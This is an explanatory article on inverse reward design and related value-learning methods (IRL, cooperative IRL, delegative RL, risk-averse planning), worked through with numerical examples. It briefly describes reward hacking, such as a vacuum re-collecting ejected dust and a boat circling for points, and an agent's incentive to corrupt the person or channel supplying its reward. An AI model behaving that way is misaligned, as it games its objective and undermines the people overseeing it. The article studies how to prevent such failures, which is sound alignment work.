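# Inverse Reward Design and Learning Human Values from an Advisor's Guidance

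## Why an agent might infer its reward function instead of being given it

In inverse reward design, an AI agent infers what its designer wanted from the objective the designer wrote down, while allowing that the written objective may be wrong. Related methods let an agent learn its goal from people's behaviour, their answers to questions, or the decisions they make when the agent hands them control. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn to collect numerical reward, usually takes a simpler approach. A person writes a rule that scores behaviour, and the agent treats that score as the definition of success.

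*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to drive to a target. Alice expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a rule that rewards reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She does not think of lava. When the robot later meets some, the rule does not penalise driving through it, and the robot is destroyed.

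The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the robot's position on the map. An *action* is a move, and a table of probabilities gives the next state for each state and action. A *policy* assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action, and the resulting run of states and actions is a *trajectory*. The *reward function* attaches a number to each state or trajectory, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues further assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, the properties of a trajectory that might matter:

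r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the trajectory, the φs are its feature counts (cells of grass crossed, cells of dirt crossed) and the ws are weights.

Suppose Alice gives a robot 20 points for reaching the target, −1 for each cell of dirt and −2 for each cell of grass. A route over ten cells of dirt scores 10. A shortcut over four cells of dirt and three of lava scores 16 because lava has a weight of zero, so the robot takes the shortcut. If Alice had thought of lava and given it −100 per cell, the shortcut would have scored −284. The rule she wrote is the *proxy reward*, and the rule that includes the −100 for lava is the *intended reward*. The two give identical scores on any map without lava, so her tests on such maps could not have revealed the mistake.

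### Side effects and reward hacking

Alice's robot shows a negative side effect, in which the agent harms something that matters because the stated reward omits it. King Midas had the same problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food and his family. Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the agent earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect it again, and a boat in a racing game that circles in place picking up points and never finishes the race.

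Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that misspecified goals become a bigger problem as machines become more capable. His example is a recommendation system that maximises engagement. Critics have faulted such systems for promoting polarising, addictive or extremist material, and the systems promote it because they are good at finding what people will engage with. A more capable optimiser finds more of the gaps between the stated and the intended goal, and people use it where those gaps do more harm.

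Alice could solve the lava problem by adding lava to the list. But the thesis also gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily large losses for the person. The result depends on the listed goods competing with the unlisted ones for shared resources, so that an agent that keeps increasing the listed goods keeps depleting the others. A longer list therefore helps only if it is complete or someone keeps revising it.

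Designers also can't easily do without reward functions. Almost nobody can write by hand a policy that steers a robot through a cluttered room. The problem became manageable because designers could state a goal and let an optimiser find the route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore keep the reward function, but their agent treats what Alice wrote as an observation about the reward she intended and remains uncertain about whatever that observation leaves open.

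### Learning a reward from choices

An agent that is uncertain in this way needs a rule for learning from evidence, and Bayesian updating supplies one. The agent starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, its *prior*. After seeing a person do something, it multiplies each probability by how likely that act would be if the candidate were the intended reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The outcome is the *posterior*:

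P(reward | act) ∝ P(act | reward) × P(reward)

The first factor on the right requires a model of how people choose. One could assume that they always pick the best option. That assumption is brittle, because a single slip by the person would give the correct candidate a probability of zero, and no later evidence could revive it. Most of the work in this field instead uses the *softmax* model (also called the Boltzmann model), in which better options are more likely but none is impossible:

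P(option a) = exp(β × value of a) / sum over all options b of exp(β × value of b)

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. A person choosing between options worth 1 and 0 picks the better one with probability 0.5 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1, and 0.993 at β = 5.

Suppose the agent considers two candidate reward functions. In the first, dirt is worth 1 and grass 0, and in the second, the values are swapped. The agent starts by giving them equal probability, then watches Alice choose the dirt path. With β = 1, the probability of the first candidate rises to 0.73. Five such choices multiply the odds by e five times, to about 148 to 1, or a probability of 0.993. With β = 5, a single choice has the same effect as those five. If Alice cuts across the grass on one of the five walks, the odds at β = 1 end at about 20 to 1, so the agent is less confident but still correctly favours the first candidate.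 With β = 0, the agent learns nothing, however many choices it watches.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the values, so someone who cares five times as much makes the same choices as someone who chooses five times as carefully. An agent that sees only the choices cannot tell these two people apart, so it has to make an assumption about β.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the reward design problem

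*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, the reverse of planning, which produces behaviour from a reward function. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, expressed the worry behind it in 1960, when he wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Stuart Russell posed the technical problem in 1998 in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and two years later Andrew Ng and Russell derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

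Ng and Russell also identified a problem that has persisted ever since, which is that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. They called this degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour at all. They proposed a heuristic that prefers the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Later researchers modelled behaviour as noisy choice. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) put an explicit prior on rewards, and Ziebart and colleagues (2008) gave whole trajectories softmax probabilities. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described maximum causal entropy, which descends from Ziebart's work, as the most popular formulation at that time.

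Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that degeneracy matters little for some purposes. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, yet the policy it produces performs nearly as well as the expert's when judged by that unknown function. This is reassuring if the agent stays in the setting where the expert performed. But the reason to learn a reward function instead of copying the expert's actions is to guide behaviour in new settings, and two reward functions that agree in the expert's setting, such as a lawn, may disagree completely about something new, such as lava.

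A second line of work began with how designers choose rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto observe in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement learning takes rewards as given without specifying their source. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treated the choice of reward as an optimisation problem in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They assume a distribution of environments and a *fitness function* that scores the agent's whole history. They then search the space of reward functions for the one that leads a learning agent to the highest expected fitness.

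For an agent with limited powers, the best reward function may not be the fitness function itself. Sorg, Singh and Lewis build on this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by choosing the agent's internal rewards to serve the designer's goals. Choosing a proxy reward that makes an agent do well by a different, true standard became known as the *reward design problem*. These papers address the agent's limitations, while inverse reward design addresses those of a designer who knows the true standard but writes it down imperfectly.

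### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

If a robot watches someone's morning routine and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer, correctly, that the person wants coffee, adopting that reward as its own would make the robot want coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this flaw as easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of satisfying the person's reward. The paper treats as more serious the assumption that the person acts as if nobody were watching, since making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach coffee-making. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps and pointed out where the spare beans are, and if it asked questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

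Their alternative is a game with two players, a human and a robot. Its ingredients are:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- probabilities for the next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
- a starting distribution over states and θ, which both players know;
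- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the robot both see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a bonus for either.

A small example from the paper shows why teaching differs from performing. The human can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Then the robot, with no further guidance, makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human acting as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. The robot infers that θ is above one half, estimates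 it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that paperclips and staples were worth about the same and made 50 of each, worth 50. The human's choice would have lost 0.04 on the first turn and gained 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the isolated expert's behaviour is not, in general, part of the best joint strategy, even when the robot expects that behaviour.

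They also prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with a partly hidden state. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θs. It follows that an optimal robot can act on just the current state and its posterior over θ. The reduced problem may still be very hard to solve, but the reduction makes precise the idea that the robot needs to retain only updated probabilities from past guidance.

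The game makes the strong assumption that the human knows the reward function completely from the first move. It also assumes that there is one human and that the parameter θ stays fixed throughout, so it can't represent a person who is unsure of their own values or changes their mind halfway. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Hadfield-Menell called the game the simplest base case of a wider class, *assistance games*, and said that the real situation involves many people and rewards that change. He presented assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis, and doubted that the Bayesian inference methods then available could track uncertainty about goals well enough for very advanced systems.

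Two proposals from 2017 fit this frame. In inverse reward design, the human's move is to write a proxy reward. In *delegative inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed by Vanessa Kosoy, who applies learning theory to AI alignment, the agent can let an advisor choose the next action, and only the advisor sees the reward. This proposal makes the demanding assumption that the advisor's most likely action is always the best one. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) soon replaced that assumption with a weaker one, but it lets the agent see the reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, announced a paper on the later version in *New paper* (2019).

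### Four channels for learning values

Kosoy distinguishes four ways an agent might learn someone's values. The most speculative is *reverse engineering*, in which the agent obtains a complete specification of a person, such as an uploaded brain, and deduces the person's values from it. Kosoy thinks this is unrealistic and mainly useful for thought experiments that test definitions of imperfect rationality.

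Inverse reinforcement learning learns from *demonstration*, and so does delegation, since the agent watches what the advisor does when given the decision. But people can demonstrate a preference only as far as they can satisfy it. Kosoy imagines being offered a chess game against Kasparov, with $100 to the winner. She would refuse because she would lose. An AI that could beat Kasparov could not tell from her refusal whether she fears losing, has no use for money or objects to chess.

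*Informal communication* means natural language, including advice in words, or any other signal whose meaning the agent has to learn. Hadfield-Menell pointed out in the same interview that plain inverse reinforcement learning handles it badly, because a system that treats speech only as behaviour to imitate learns how the person would like it to talk, even though the person was trying to describe a goal.

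*Formal communication* uses messages whose meaning is fixed in advance, such as a written reward function, a reward signal that someone enters by hand, or a verdict on a hypothetical case. It avoids the Kasparov problem because judging a result is often far easier than producing it. But human values are complicated and hard to write down precisely, and a reward signal for a distant goal may give the agent almost no information until it reaches the goal. A signal entered by hand also goes wrong if something corrupts the person or the channel to the agent, and an agent that maximises the signal has a reason to cause that corruption. Alice's proxy reward is a formal message, and so are her answers if the robot asks her to choose between candidate rewards. Inverse reward design still treats such messages as having a fixed meaning, but doesn't require them to be correct.

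## Inferring the intended reward from the stated one

Alice adjusted her rule until the robot behaved well on the maps she had in mind. The rule is therefore good evidence of how she wants the robot to behave on those maps, and much weaker evidence about anything those maps don't contain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this precise by modeling how a designer arrives at a proxy reward, then using that model to infer which intended rewards could have led her to write it.

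### The reward design problem and its inverse

The forward description adapts the reward design problem that Singh and colleagues had studied for agents with limited powers. It has four parts:

- r\*, the intended reward;
- M̃, a *world model*, meaning a Markov decision process without its reward function, which here stands for the training environment;
- R̃, the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write;
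- π(ξ | r̃, M̃), an *agent model*, which gives the probability that the robot follows trajectory ξ in M̃ if it receives the proxy r̃.

The designer knows r\* and looks for the proxy in R̃ that makes the robot do best in M̃, as judged by r\*. Researchers still use this forward problem. *RDA* (2026) replaces r\* with an instruction, such as a text or a video, and searches for the reward function whose trained policy best follows the instruction.

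In the inverse problem, the robot has M̃, R̃, π, the proxy r̃ that the designer chose, and a space R of candidates for r\*. Its task is to recover r\*, or at least a posterior over R. The robot may now be operating in an environment quite different from M̃, so it has to distinguish the two.

The inference assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour with high intended value in the training environment. Under this assumption, Alice makes no mistake by leaving lava out of her rule, because no rule that mentioned lava would have done better on her maps. Her job is also easier than it looks, because she only has to get the incentives right for one environment, not for every environment the robot might enter.

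*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead models the proxy as independent of the environment once the intended reward is fixed. Alice would then be equally likely to write a given rule for a lava field or a lawn, so knowing which she had in mind would not help the robot interpret the rule. In inverse reward design, the robot uses that knowledge to distinguish a zero she chose deliberately from one she left by oversight.

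### The likelihood and the posterior

With linear rewards, a reward function is a list of weights. Write w̃ for the proxy's weights and w for the weights of a candidate intended reward. The robot first works out what the proxy would make it do in the training environment, and records the average feature counts:

φ̃ = average of φ(ξ), with ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃)

The candidate's verdict on that behaviour is the weighted sum w·φ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then treat the writing of a proxy as a softmax choice among all the proxies in R̃:

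P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Z̃(w) = sum over all proxies v in R̃ of exp(β w·φ̃ᵥ)

Here φ̃ᵥ stands for the feature counts that proxy v would produce. The rationality parameter β says how good the designer is at choosing proxies, and the *normalising constant* Z̃(w) makes the probabilities of all the possible proxies sum to one. If the proxies form a continuous range, the sum becomes an integral. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior:

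P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The proxy's weights enter this formula only through φ̃. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that the inference depends on the behaviour a proxy produces, not on the weights themselves.

### Two routes across a lawn

Suppose Alice's training map offers two routes to the target. Route D takes six steps, all on dirt, and route G takes four, two of them on grass. Each step has a reward of −1, and Alice's intended weight for a cell of grass is either 0 or −3, which the robot initially considers equally likely. Of the two proxy rewards she could write, Alice chooses the grass-averse one, which sends the robot along D, over the indifferent one, which sends it along G.

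If grass is harmless, D is worth −6 and G is worth −4. If grass has a weight of −3, D is still worth −6, but G is worth −4 − 2 × 3 = −10. With β = 1, the likelihoods are:

| Intended grass weight | Value of D | Value of G | Probability that Alice writes the grass-averse proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −4 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.119 |
| −3 | −6 | −10 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰) = 0.982 |

The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the posterior probability of −3 is 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.119) = 0.89. If Alice had written the indifferent proxy, the probability of −3 would have been 0.02 by the same calculation.

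This version assumes that the robot always takes the best route under its proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model the robot as slightly random, choosing trajectories by the softmax rule. If the grass-averse proxy gives grass −3 and the indifferent one gives it 0, the robot takes route D with probability 0.98 under the first proxy and 0.12 under the second. Alice's two options then differ a little less in their results, so the posterior for −3 falls to 0.87.

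Once the proxy's grass penalty is large enough to send the robot along D, a harsher penalty teaches the robot nothing more, at least if it optimises exactly. The two routes tie at a grass weight of −1, so the robot takes D and draws the same conclusion whether the proxy's weight is −1.5 or −50. The intended weight is uncertain in the same way, because a designer whose true weight is −30 would write the grass-averse proxy almost every time and a designer whose true weight is −3 would write it 98% of the time, so the choice hardly distinguishes them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that as β grows without limit, the evidence becomes a constraint that the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative. Here that means only that the intended grass weight is −1 or lower.

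### What the proxy cannot settle

If we add a third feature, the number of lava cells crossed, its count is zero for both routes. A candidate's lava weight then contributes nothing to w·φ̃ or to any term of Z̃(w), so every lava weight has the same likelihood and the robot's beliefs about lava stay where its prior put them. (This assumes that the prior treats the weights as independent. If the robot believed beforehand that people who dislike grass also dislike lava, it would learn a little about lava from the grass.) A robot that takes the proxy literally gives lava a weight of zero. The inverse reward design robot stays uncertain about that weight, so a risk-averse planner can steer around the lava.

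A feature can also stay uncertain even when the training environment contains it. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. She starts with a rule that only penalises price, sees the assistant pick a $6 flight, adds a penalty for stops, and gets the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She never notices that she forgot to penalise red-eyes, because the assistant doesn't wrongly choose one after that. The assistant can infer from her final rule only that the nonstop flight was the best on offer, not how she would rank the flights she turned down. A later choice between a cheap red-eye and a more expensive daytime flight depends on that ranking.

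Because the robot does not take the stated numbers literally, it also avoids mistaking means for ends. Designers often reward both, because frequent small rewards speed up learning, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes. For example, a designer who cares only about arrival might still reward the robot for each step towards the target. A robot that took this reward literally would treat progress as valuable in itself. Under inverse reward design, a candidate reward for arrival alone is as likely as one that also rewards progress, provided that the training behaviour scores equally well against the alternatives under both. The robot therefore remains uncertain whether progress matters in itself.

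### Why the normalising constant matters and is hard to compute

Although it would be convenient to use only the numerator, the robot needs Z̃(w) to learn anything from Alice's choice in the two-route example. Route D is worth −6 under both candidates, so the numerators are equal. The evidence comes from comparing D with what Alice could have had instead, and Z̃(w) supplies that comparison.

In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) show the same failure with demonstrations. Their robot arm has to learn from a person whether to carry a cup horizontally or vertically. If it ignores the normalizing constant and assumes the person is highly rational, it always concludes that the cup should be vertical, even when the person wants the opposite. They prove that ignoring the constant is safe if the constant is the same for every candidate reward, but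 this seldom holds in practice.

Z̃(w) takes a lot of computation because each term requires the feature counts of one possible proxy, and to get them the robot has to plan what it would do in the training environment with that proxy. Four features with ten possible weights each make 10,000 proxies and as many planning problems. If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many. Mindermann and colleagues save work by storing the trajectories for each proxy and reusing them for every candidate intended reward. Even so, they cut their set of candidate rewards from a million to ten thousand in the one experiment where they ran the exact method.

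Statisticians call a problem like this *doubly intractable* because it has two constants that are hard to compute. One makes the posterior sum to one over all candidate rewards. Standard sampling methods avoid computing it because they use only the ratio of two candidates' posterior probabilities, where it cancels. The other, Z̃(w), differs between candidates, so it remains in the ratio.

### Approximating the constant by sampling proxies

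Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. In the first, the robot draws N proxies at random, plans once for each, and sums over those alone. They found that it helped to add one more term for the candidate w itself:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + sum over the sampled proxies of exp(β w·φᵢ)

Here φᵢ holds the feature counts for the i-th sampled proxy, and φ_w holds the counts the robot would produce if it optimised w. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell suggests that the extra term helps because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials. The behaviour that optimises w gives the largest term, but a random sample can easily miss that behaviour. Hoegerman and Losey give this idea some support in the related case of demonstrations, where they prove that the error from replacing the whole constant with its largest term vanishes as β grows.

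In the two-route example, suppose the robot samples a single proxy and draws the indifferent one. Without the extra term, it estimates the constant for a grass weight of −3 as e⁻¹⁰, so the "probability" that Alice writes the grass-averse proxy is e⁻⁶ / e⁻¹⁰, or about 55. With the extra term, it gets the correct probability, 0.982. The posterior for −3 is 0.998 without the term and 0.94 with it, and the exact value is 0.89.

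The formula above follows the thesis, which differs from both versions of the original paper. In the preprint, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print the first term of equation 3 as w·φ_w, with no exponential. This can't be what they meant, because for a grass weight of −3 it would add −6 to a few tiny positive numbers, and dividing by the result would give a negative probability. The conference version has exp(w·φ_w), which restores the exponential but leaves out β. That agrees with the thesis when β = 1, but at any other value it puts the candidate's own behaviour on a different scale from the sampled behaviour. The thesis version, exp(β w·φ_w), is therefore the one to use.

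### Treating the proxy as imagined demonstrations

The second approximation compares the proxy's behaviour with all possible trajectories instead of all possible proxies:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w), where Z(w) = (sum over all trajectories ξ of exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

This is the posterior that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning would give after β separate demonstrations, each with feature counts φ̃. The robot plans in the training environment using Alice's proxy, then infers a reward as if it had watched an expert demonstrate the resulting behavior β times. The more the robot trusts Alice's skill as a designer, the more demonstrations it assumes. Alice doesn't have to give any demonstrations herself. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, where nobody could demonstrate a task by working the motors directly.

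With two routes, two proxies and β = 1, this approximation matches the original model exactly, because each proxy corresponds to one route. At β = 2, the posterior for a grass weight of −3 is 0.985 by imagined demonstrations and 0.982 by the exact formula. The gap can be wider on a real map, where the robot could also walk in circles or pace back and forth. The second approximation counts those trajectories among the alternatives, even though Alice might not consider any proxy that produces them. But it needs no list of proxies, and the robot can use existing inverse reinforcement learning algorithms.

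### Adding a constant to the features changes nothing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that both versions of the posterior stay the same if every trajectory in the training environment has its feature counts shifted by the same amounts φ₀.

The proof has two steps. First, the shift does not change the robot's behaviour, because under any proxy every trajectory gains the same extra reward and the ranking of trajectories stays the same. The proxy's feature counts therefore change from φ̃ to φ̃ + φ₀. Second, this change multiplies both the numerator of the likelihood and every term in the normalising constant by exp(β w·φ₀), so the factor cancels. In the imagined-demonstrations version, the shift multiplies each trajectory's term by exp(w·φ₀), and raising the sum to the power β gives the same factor.

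Suppose the robot's software counts the starting cell as grass by mistake. Route D now has one cell of grass and route G has three. With a grass weight of −3, D is worth −9 and G is worth −13, which is still a difference of 4. With a weight of 0, nothing changes. The posterior for −3 therefore stays at 0.89. A robot that used only the numerators would have lowered its posterior for −3 from 0.5 to 0.05, because D is now worth three points less under that candidate.

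The shift has to apply to whole trajectories. Adding one to a feature at every *step* would penalise or favour longer routes, unless all trajectories have the same number of steps. Proposition 1 also gives a reason to prefer the thesis version of equation 3. If the first term lacks β, the shift multiplies it by exp(w·φ₀) but multiplies the sampled terms by exp(β w·φ₀), so these factors don't cancel unless β is 1.

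A proxy therefore carries information only about differences between trajectories that were possible in training. No route on Alice's map crosses lava, so the robot can't learn from her proxy how she values it. The same would be true if every route crossed exactly one cell of lava. To learn how she values lava, the robot needs evidence from a setting where some routes cross more of it than others.

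### The parallel with how people interpret language

If a friend says that some of the apples are red, most listeners conclude that not all of them are. The sentence does not literally imply this, but listeners reason that a speaker who knew all the apples were red would have said so. The philosopher Paul Grice set out this kind of reasoning in 1975, and his work shaped much of modern *pragmatics*, the study of how context and available alternatives affect what an utterance conveys.

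Later models express it with two levels of Bayesian inference. Suppose that either all the apples are red or only some are, with equal probability. A *literal listener* takes "some" to mean "at least some", so on hearing it, this listener gives each case a probability of one half. On hearing "all", the listener is certain that all the apples are red. A speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would assign to the truth after hearing it. If all the apples are red, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores one half, so the speaker says "some" a third of the time. If only some are red, the speaker has to say "some". A *pragmatic listener* who hears "some" and reasons about this speaker gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 that only some are red.

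Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe inverse reward design as a pragmatic interpretation of rewards. The literal listener is a robot that optimises the proxy reward in the training environment. The speaker is the designer, who chooses a proxy with that robot in mind. The pragmatic listener is the inverse reward design robot, which infers what the designer wanted from her choice of this proxy over the others.

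Jeon and colleagues show that the resemblance is more than an analogy. They describe many kinds of human feedback as a softmax choice from a set of options, with a *grounding function* that translates each option into robot behaviour. A demonstration is a choice among trajectories, which need no translation. A proxy is a choice among the rewards in R̃, each grounded in the behaviour it would produce in training. An instruction in words is a choice among the sentences the person might have used, each grounded in the trajectories consistent with it. For instructions, their formula is equivalent to the *rational speech acts* model, a standard account of pragmatic reasoning. Under this model, a robot told not to go into the water should not just stand still. Standing still is consistent with the instruction, but a person who wanted that would have asked for it.

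In this model, the absence of a penalty is evidence about what Alice wants only if including it would have changed the route on her map. A lava penalty would have changed nothing there, so she had no reason to write one whether she minded lava or not. The robot therefore can't conclude that she doesn't mind lava, a dangerous inference that the comparison seems to invite. It can learn from the grass penalty she included, because leaving that out would have changed the route.

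### What the robot must know in advance

This reasoning depends on the robot having accurate knowledge of the training environment. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that Alice's map also had a three-step route with one cell of lava. Her proxy gives lava a weight of zero, so on that imagined map it would have sent the robot through the lava. If lava were worth −100 to her, she would practically never have written such a proxy, while if lava were harmless, she would have chosen it over a lava-averse one with a probability of 0.95. The robot therefore mistakes her omission of lava for evidence that she is happy for it to cross lava, and it is more confident of this than the literal robot was.

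Designers often test on more than one map, which makes the training environment harder to describe but also more informative. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. They assume that each proxy depends only on the intended reward and its own environment, so the robot can multiply the likelihoods:

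P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × P(w̃₂ | w, M̃₂) × …

Hadfield-Menell reports two user studies of this method. In the first, 30 people recruited online adjusted sliders to set reward weights for five small grid maps, either one map at a time or with a single reward for all five. Working map by map took less time and led to lower regret on 100 new maps. Participants also found it easier, with an average rating of 5.49 against 2.35 on a seven-point scale. The advantage in regret remained when the single reward also went through inverse reward design. A second study, with 60 people and a simulated robot arm, gave similar results for time and regret. Because the researchers in both studies showed participants the trajectory the reward should produce, the results are good evidence that people find it easier to write several local proxies than one global one, but weaker evidence about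 designers who have to decide for themselves what they want.

The robot also needs to know which proxies the designer could have written. Suppose Alice had two grass-averse proxies to choose from, with weights of −2 and −5, and one indifferent proxy. Either grass-averse proxy leads to route D. If she writes one of them, the posterior for an intended weight of −3 is 0.82 instead of 0.89. With ten grass-averse proxies it would be 0.63, because even a designer who did not mind grass would often have picked one of the ten by chance. The posterior changes only because the robot assumes a different set of options. Jeon and colleagues warn that, in general, when nobody has shown the person an explicit list of options, the robot has to guess the set, and a wrong guess can make its inference worse.

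Finally, the candidate rewards must include one close to the intended reward, because Bayesian updating only redistributes probability among the candidates it starts with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. In their maps, lava is red, grass is green and targets are yellow, which on a screen is pure red plus pure green. A reward that is linear in these values must therefore value a target at the sum of lava and grass. Alice wants to penalise lava and grass and reward targets, but two penalties can't add up to a reward. No choice of weights describes what she wants, so no amount of evidence would lead the robot to it.

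The candidate rewards can be more complex than the proxies. Mindermann and colleagues infer intended rewards with hundreds of interactions between features, using only linear proxies. A richer space of candidates requires more computation and makes the result depend more on the prior. The inference also still relies on the assumption that designers err at random and choose worse proxies less often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may err systematically and name studies with human designers as a next step.

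## Acting on an uncertain reward and asking the designer more

When Alice's robot reaches the lava field, it has to pick a route even though its posterior contains no information about lava. Suppose it thinks a cell of the unfamiliar red ground is equally likely to have a weight of −100 (dangerous), 0 (harmless) or +100 (full of gold). The dirt route is worth 10 points in every case, while the shortcut over three red cells is worth −284, 16 or 316.

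### Planning with the average reward

The most obvious rule is to maximise expected reward. But when rewards are linear in the features, averaging over the posterior gives

average of w·φ(ξ) = w̄·φ(ξ)

where w̄ is the posterior mean. The robot therefore plans exactly as if it were certain of w̄, and the spread of the posterior has no effect. In the example, the mean weight is zero and the shortcut has an expected value of 16, so the robot drives into the lava, just as a robot that took Alice's rule literally would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this rule throws away the uncertainty that the inference took so much work to obtain.

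A more pessimistic prior would protect the robot. The detour loses six points and the shortcut crosses three red cells, so an expected-reward planner takes the detour whenever the mean weight on red cells is below −2. But the protection would then come from whoever chose the prior, and they would have to be suitably pessimistic about every feature Alice might forget.

### Planning for the worst case

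Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot risk-averse. It draws a set of candidate weights from the posterior and looks for the trajectory that does best under the least favourable candidate:

ξ\* = the trajectory with the largest value of min over w of w·φ(ξ)

The shortcut's worst case is −284 and the dirt route's is 10, so the robot takes the dirt route.

In this version, a single worst candidate applies to the whole trajectory. The second version takes the minimum separately at each step:

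ξ\* = the trajectory with the largest value of the sum over its states s of min over w of w·φ(s)

The per-step rule is more conservative than the trajectory-wide rule. Suppose one candidate gives red ground −5 and blue ground 0, and another gives red ground 0 and blue ground −5. A route that crosses one cell of each is worth −5 under either candidate, so the trajectory-wide rule scores it at −5. The per-step rule takes the worst value for each cell separately and scores the route at −10, a total that neither candidate gives. If a detour reduces the reward by 7 points, the robot crosses the coloured ground under the trajectory-wide rule and goes around it under the per-step rule.

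The rules also differ in how hard they are to compute. Taking the minimum at each state produces an ordinary reward function, so any standard planner can use it. The trajectory-wide minimum doesn't generally split into a sum over states, so the robot needs a different method, such as linear programming.

In a preliminary comparison, the per-step rule was substantially more robust than the trajectory-wide rule, and this choice mattered more than any other the researchers varied. They suspect this is because the per-step rule can use different samples for different kinds of ground, such as one that gives red ground a low reward and another that gives blue ground a low reward, while the trajectory-wide rule needs a single sample that gives both a low reward. Suppose there are three unfamiliar kinds of ground, and each independently gets a low reward in a tenth of the samples. With 100 samples,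 each kind will almost certainly get a low reward in at least one, but there is only about a 10% chance that any sample gives all three a low reward.

Later work has tried less extreme forms of caution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) concerns models that score the intermediate steps of a solution. It ranks several reward hypotheses by the score each one assigns, then takes a weighted average that favours the lower scores and the more reliable hypotheses. Putting all the weight on the lowest score would give the worst case, and equal weights would give the mean. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes the worst case over a different set, the rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy on a reference policy's behaviour. If the reference policy never crosses lava, that correlation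 doesn't constrain the reward for lava, so the choice of reference policy matters much as Alice's choice of training map does.

### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Adding a constant to the features of every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged, and it leaves the choice of an expected-reward planner unchanged too. It can change the choice of a worst-case planner. Consider two routes and two candidate rewards:

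| Route | Value under candidate 1 | Value under candidate 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Right | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The robot goes right. Now suppose a programmer shifts the features so that the left route's counts are all zero. The left route is then worth 0 under both candidates, while the right route is worth 2 under the first and −3 under the second. The robot now goes left, although the difference in reward between the routes is the same as before under each candidate. In general, if one option has all its features at zero, a worst-case planner picks another option only if that option has a higher reward under every candidate. The zero point of a feature is usually an accident of how someone encoded it, so it is a bad basis for a decision.

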